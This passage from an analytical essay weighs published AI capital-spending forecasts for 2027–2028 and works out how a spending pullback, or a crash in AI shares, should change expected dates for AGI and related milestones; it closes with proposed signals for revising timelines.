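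The verdicts on 2025 are firmer than those on late 2026 because a year of spending figures followed. Most of the late-2026 verdicts rest on the reasons people gave and on data about orders placed months earlier. Five of the twelve rows are about Microsoft, so they should not count as five separate warnings about the sector.

The neocloud row is the closest to a genuine pullback. Some neoclouds could not finance what they had planned to build, and only the behavior of stronger companies prevented a sector-wide fall. The OpenAI row deserves more attention than its low confidence rating suggests, because it is the only alarm that began with what customers paid for AI.

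Nobody has tried any of these tests on a sector-wide fall in AI spending. A forecaster who called every alarm since January 2025 false would have done well so far, but so would someone who had dismissed every warning about house prices up to 2006, before prices fell.

### What published forecasts already assume

A forecaster also needs to know how much slowing others already expect. 央广网's *算力狂欢的“倒计时”* (2026), a Chinese summary of research by banks and consultancies, gives most of the forecasts below. UBS's figures come from Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*, and Bloomberg Intelligence's come from 中财网. The consensus figures are calculated from Vanguard's rounded totals. The forecasters cover different groups of companies, so small differences between their forecasts mean little.

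| Forecaster | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | Nearly 100%, to $1.4 trillion | Little or none from quarter to quarter by early 2028 |
| Goldman Sachs | 50% | – |
| Consensus | About 42% | About 9% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | About 40% | High single digits |
| UBS | 25% | 6% |
| Entext | About 25% | – |
| Morgan Stanley | – | 12% |
| Capital Economics | – | About −10% |

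These forecasters disagree widely about 2027 but agree that growth will be slow in 2028, though only Capital Economics expects an outright fall. Two Chinese buyers have also hinted at a slowdown. Alibaba said in the autumn that it might lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centers, and Tencent was considering how to get more from its AI spending in 2028.

Even the consensus forecast, in which spending stays above a trillion dollars a year, implies that growth in computing will slow markedly. A crude measure of everything the hyperscalers have bought is the sum of Vanguard's yearly figures since 2020, which grows by 65% in 2026, 56% in 2027, 39% in 2028 and 22% in 2030. This measure doesn't account for worn-out equipment or better chips, and not all the money goes to AI. Still, anyone whose timeline assumes that computing will keep growing at its 2026 pace already disagrees with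 the consensus. Someone whose timeline already includes the consensus forecast shouldn't lengthen it again when spending levels off in 2028 as expected.

Spending forecasts have often been wrong, mostly by being too low. In April 2025, Jander's *Why Hyperscaler Capex Could Drop in 2026* predicted a pullback of 20% to 30% based on historical norms. By December 2025, analysts expected the five largest spenders to spend just over $600 billion in 2026, a rise of 36% (IEEE ComSoc, *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025*, 2025). Four of those five, all but Oracle, are now on course to spend more than $720 billion.

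Crowds of forecasters also expected a slowdown too soon. In a workshop on Good Judgment Open's *When will NVIDIA's quarter-over-quarter Data Center revenue decline?* (2025), participants gave about a 40% chance that this revenue would fall from one quarter to the next by January 2027. But Nvidia's total revenue was still rising in the autumn of 2026, and the company expected another increase in the quarter ending that January.

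The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. In late 2025 the median expert expected the world's hyperscale data centers to reach 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Capacity was 36 gigawatts in 2024, so the forecast implies growth of only 17% a year. JPMorgan expects companies to add 151 gigawatts of data centers between 2027 and 2031. In an earlier round of the survey, the median expert expected private investment in AI to double between 2024 and 2030, to $260 billion (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

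The panel may have been too cautious. Its median expert expected the best AI model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and an OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But forecasters who guess too low during a boom could easily guess too high when it ends, so this record is not a good reason to add a fixed amount to every forecast.

### From a pullback to a later date

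The change in a timeline is roughly the change in the probability of a pullback multiplied by the delay a pullback would cause. Suppose a pullback would delay some milestone by 18 months. A report that raises the probability of a pullback from 10% to 18% adds 8% of 18 months to the expected date, or about six weeks. For a nearer milestone, the delay might be only five months, as in the earlier example with AI that can do year-long tasks. The same report would add less than two weeks to that date.

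A confirmed pullback would raise the probability from 18% to near certainty, adding about 15 months in the first case. Most of that change should therefore come when budgets and chip orders fall, with little of it at the first rumor.

Published timelines rarely include estimates of what would happen if spending fell, but work by the AI Futures Project gives a rough idea. The group forecasts when a leading laboratory would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), a new version of its model put a similar milestone about five years later than the old version did. Slower projected growth in computing and staff accounted for about one of those years, and changes in how the model treats AI research accounted for most of the rest. So reasonable disagreements about timelines can be larger than the effect of a moderate slowdown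 in spending.

The group's later forecasts moved back toward earlier dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), project leader Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly more and added a way to forecast from revenue. In this method, an AI company's revenue rises tenfold for every 15-point gain on Epoch AI's combined index of capabilities, which was climbing by about 15 points a year. If slower data-center growth cut that to 10 points a year, a tenfold rise in revenue would take 18 months instead of 12, and the milestone would come later.

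These forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so a government halt to construction would change the actual date but not the forecasts. For comparison, the median forecast on the site Metaculus in early September 2026 was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can, would arrive in February 2033, according to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. Neither these forecasts nor the Metaculus one includes a separate date for a world in which spending falls.

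### Whether a crash is evidence about AGI

The delay calculated so far comes only from lost computing power. People disagree about whether a burst bubble is also evidence that AGI is harder to build than they had believed.

One view is that investment reflects what well-informed people believe is possible. The laboratories and their largest backers see unreleased models and know how much customers pay, so a collapse in spending might be a sign that progress had stalled. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says in *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026) that researchers might meet a difficulty nobody foresees, which could cause a real financial crash because many investors expect progress to continue at its current pace.

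A crash is weaker evidence of a stall in AI progress if crashes often happen for other reasons. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 15% chance that progress will stall within two years, and that a crash is 80% likely if it does. If a crash is 25% likely without a stall, seeing one raises the probability of a stall to 36%. If it is 50% likely without a stall, the probability rises only to 22%. People who consider markets fickle therefore learn less from a crash.

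AI shares can fall sharply while the technology keeps improving. Nvidia's shares fell by about 60% in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Todd noted in *AI stocks could crash* (2024) that options prices implied about a 15% chance of Nvidia's shares halving within a year. He listed recessions, higher interest rates and geopolitical trouble as possible triggers, and thought AI companies' revenue could disappoint investors even while capabilities kept improving. He nevertheless wrote that a 50% fall in AI shares might lengthen his own timeline by a couple of years. That is a large change for an event that investors considered fairly likely, and he didn't say how much of it came from lost investment and how much from doubts about the technology.

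Others think only the loss of computing should matter. Whitfill and colleagues' model works this way, since it includes computing but not share prices. This approach avoids counting the same bad news twice, and it makes sense when a crash has an obvious outside cause. But if companies cut their orders because their latest models disappointed them, the cuts are also evidence about the models, which this approach leaves out.

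In the discussion of *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk debate, Yarrow Bouchard compares AI investment with chess. A computer's inability to play chess would have been strong evidence that AGI was far away, but AGI was not close when Deep Blue played well in 1996. Bouchard thinks financial analysts expect AI to be a fairly ordinary extension of computers and the internet. Bouchard therefore considers high investment weak evidence for AGI, but would treat a failure to earn even ordinary returns as strong evidence against it.

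A crash can lower an estimate of AGI's likelihood more than the absence of a crash raises it, but the absence must raise it somewhat. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance within some period, thinks a crash is 25% likely, and would lower the estimate to 11% after one. The estimate must then rise to 23% if no crash comes, because the weighted average of the two has to equal 20%. Bouchard can therefore treat a boom as weak evidence for AGI, but must give it some weight.

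Bouchard's argument also depends on what investors are betting on. In a blog post quoted in *‘We could hit a wall’*, an investor argues that only AGI could justify the spending planned for the next decade. If so, a crash might only mean that AGI won't come soon enough to repay the lenders, and it could still come a few years later. One of Bouchard's critics in the discussion argues that models could be worth the money if they made office workers much more productive without replacing them. If investors are counting on that, disappointing sales would be stronger evidence against AI's near-term usefulness than against AGI.

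The most sensible approach is to count the lost computing first and then ask why the crash happened. The crash is a good reason to change one's mind about feasibility if customers left because the models had stopped improving, but little reason if lenders panicked while customers kept paying and models kept improving. Direct measurements of what AI can do should usually count for more than share prices, which partly reflect investors' guesses about those same abilities.

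### What should lengthen timelines

Bouchard accuses people who expect AGI soon of making excuses for AI's failures, and people in finance have a similar habit. After hyperscalers reported their results in October 2026, a Wall Street veteran quoted in *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) acknowledged the limits on AI spending but added that "we view these constraints as healthy for the durability of the AI boom". This may be right, because slower building could prevent a glut. But someone who treats both faster and slower spending as good signs can't use spending to detect a slowdown.

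The best protection is to choose the bad signs in advance. Kokotajlo did so in December 2025, writing that AI revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would be evidence for shorter timelines, and twofold or less for longer ones. The other thresholds below are proposals, and the delays are rough judgements for someone who expects transformative AI around 2030.

| Observation | When to check | Reasonable change |
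|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies' combined revenue no more than doubles in a year | Early 2027, then yearly | 6 to 12 months later |
| Two of the four largest spenders cut their plans by at least 15%, with unchanged accounting | February to October 2027 | About 6 months later |
| Nvidia's data-center revenue falls for two quarters without a supply problem | August 2027 at the earliest | About a year later |
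| Rents for current chips fall by a third in six months while more chips stand idle | Throughout 2027, especially when CoreWeave's contracts end | 6 to 12 months later |
| AI's measured abilities grow half as fast for a year | Late 2027 | A year or more later |

These changes should not be added together, because weak demand could cause the first four at once. Someone who saw all four might reasonably add between 18 months and two years, or more if the fifth also appeared.

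The last row can lengthen timelines even if spending sets another record. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at leading laboratories twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that programmers would be about 20 times as fast when AI could replace them. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. If each doubling took ten months instead, AI could replace programmers in early 2030 rather than the spring of 2028. Most plausible spending cuts would cause a shorter delay.

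Events such as one neocloud going bankrupt or a hyperscaler leaving a site without electricity should not count as signs of a pullback. A fall in Nvidia's share price should count only if its orders then fall too.

People who expect a crash should also say what would change their minds. Transformer's *Nine AI predictions for 2026* (2026) called a crash "highly likely", if not guaranteed. AI shares fell hard that autumn, but the largest companies' spending reached a record. If by mid-2027 those companies are on course to spend a trillion dollars that year, AI revenue is still growing fourfold, and chip rents have held up, anyone who predicted a pullback for 2027 should move to shorter timelines.
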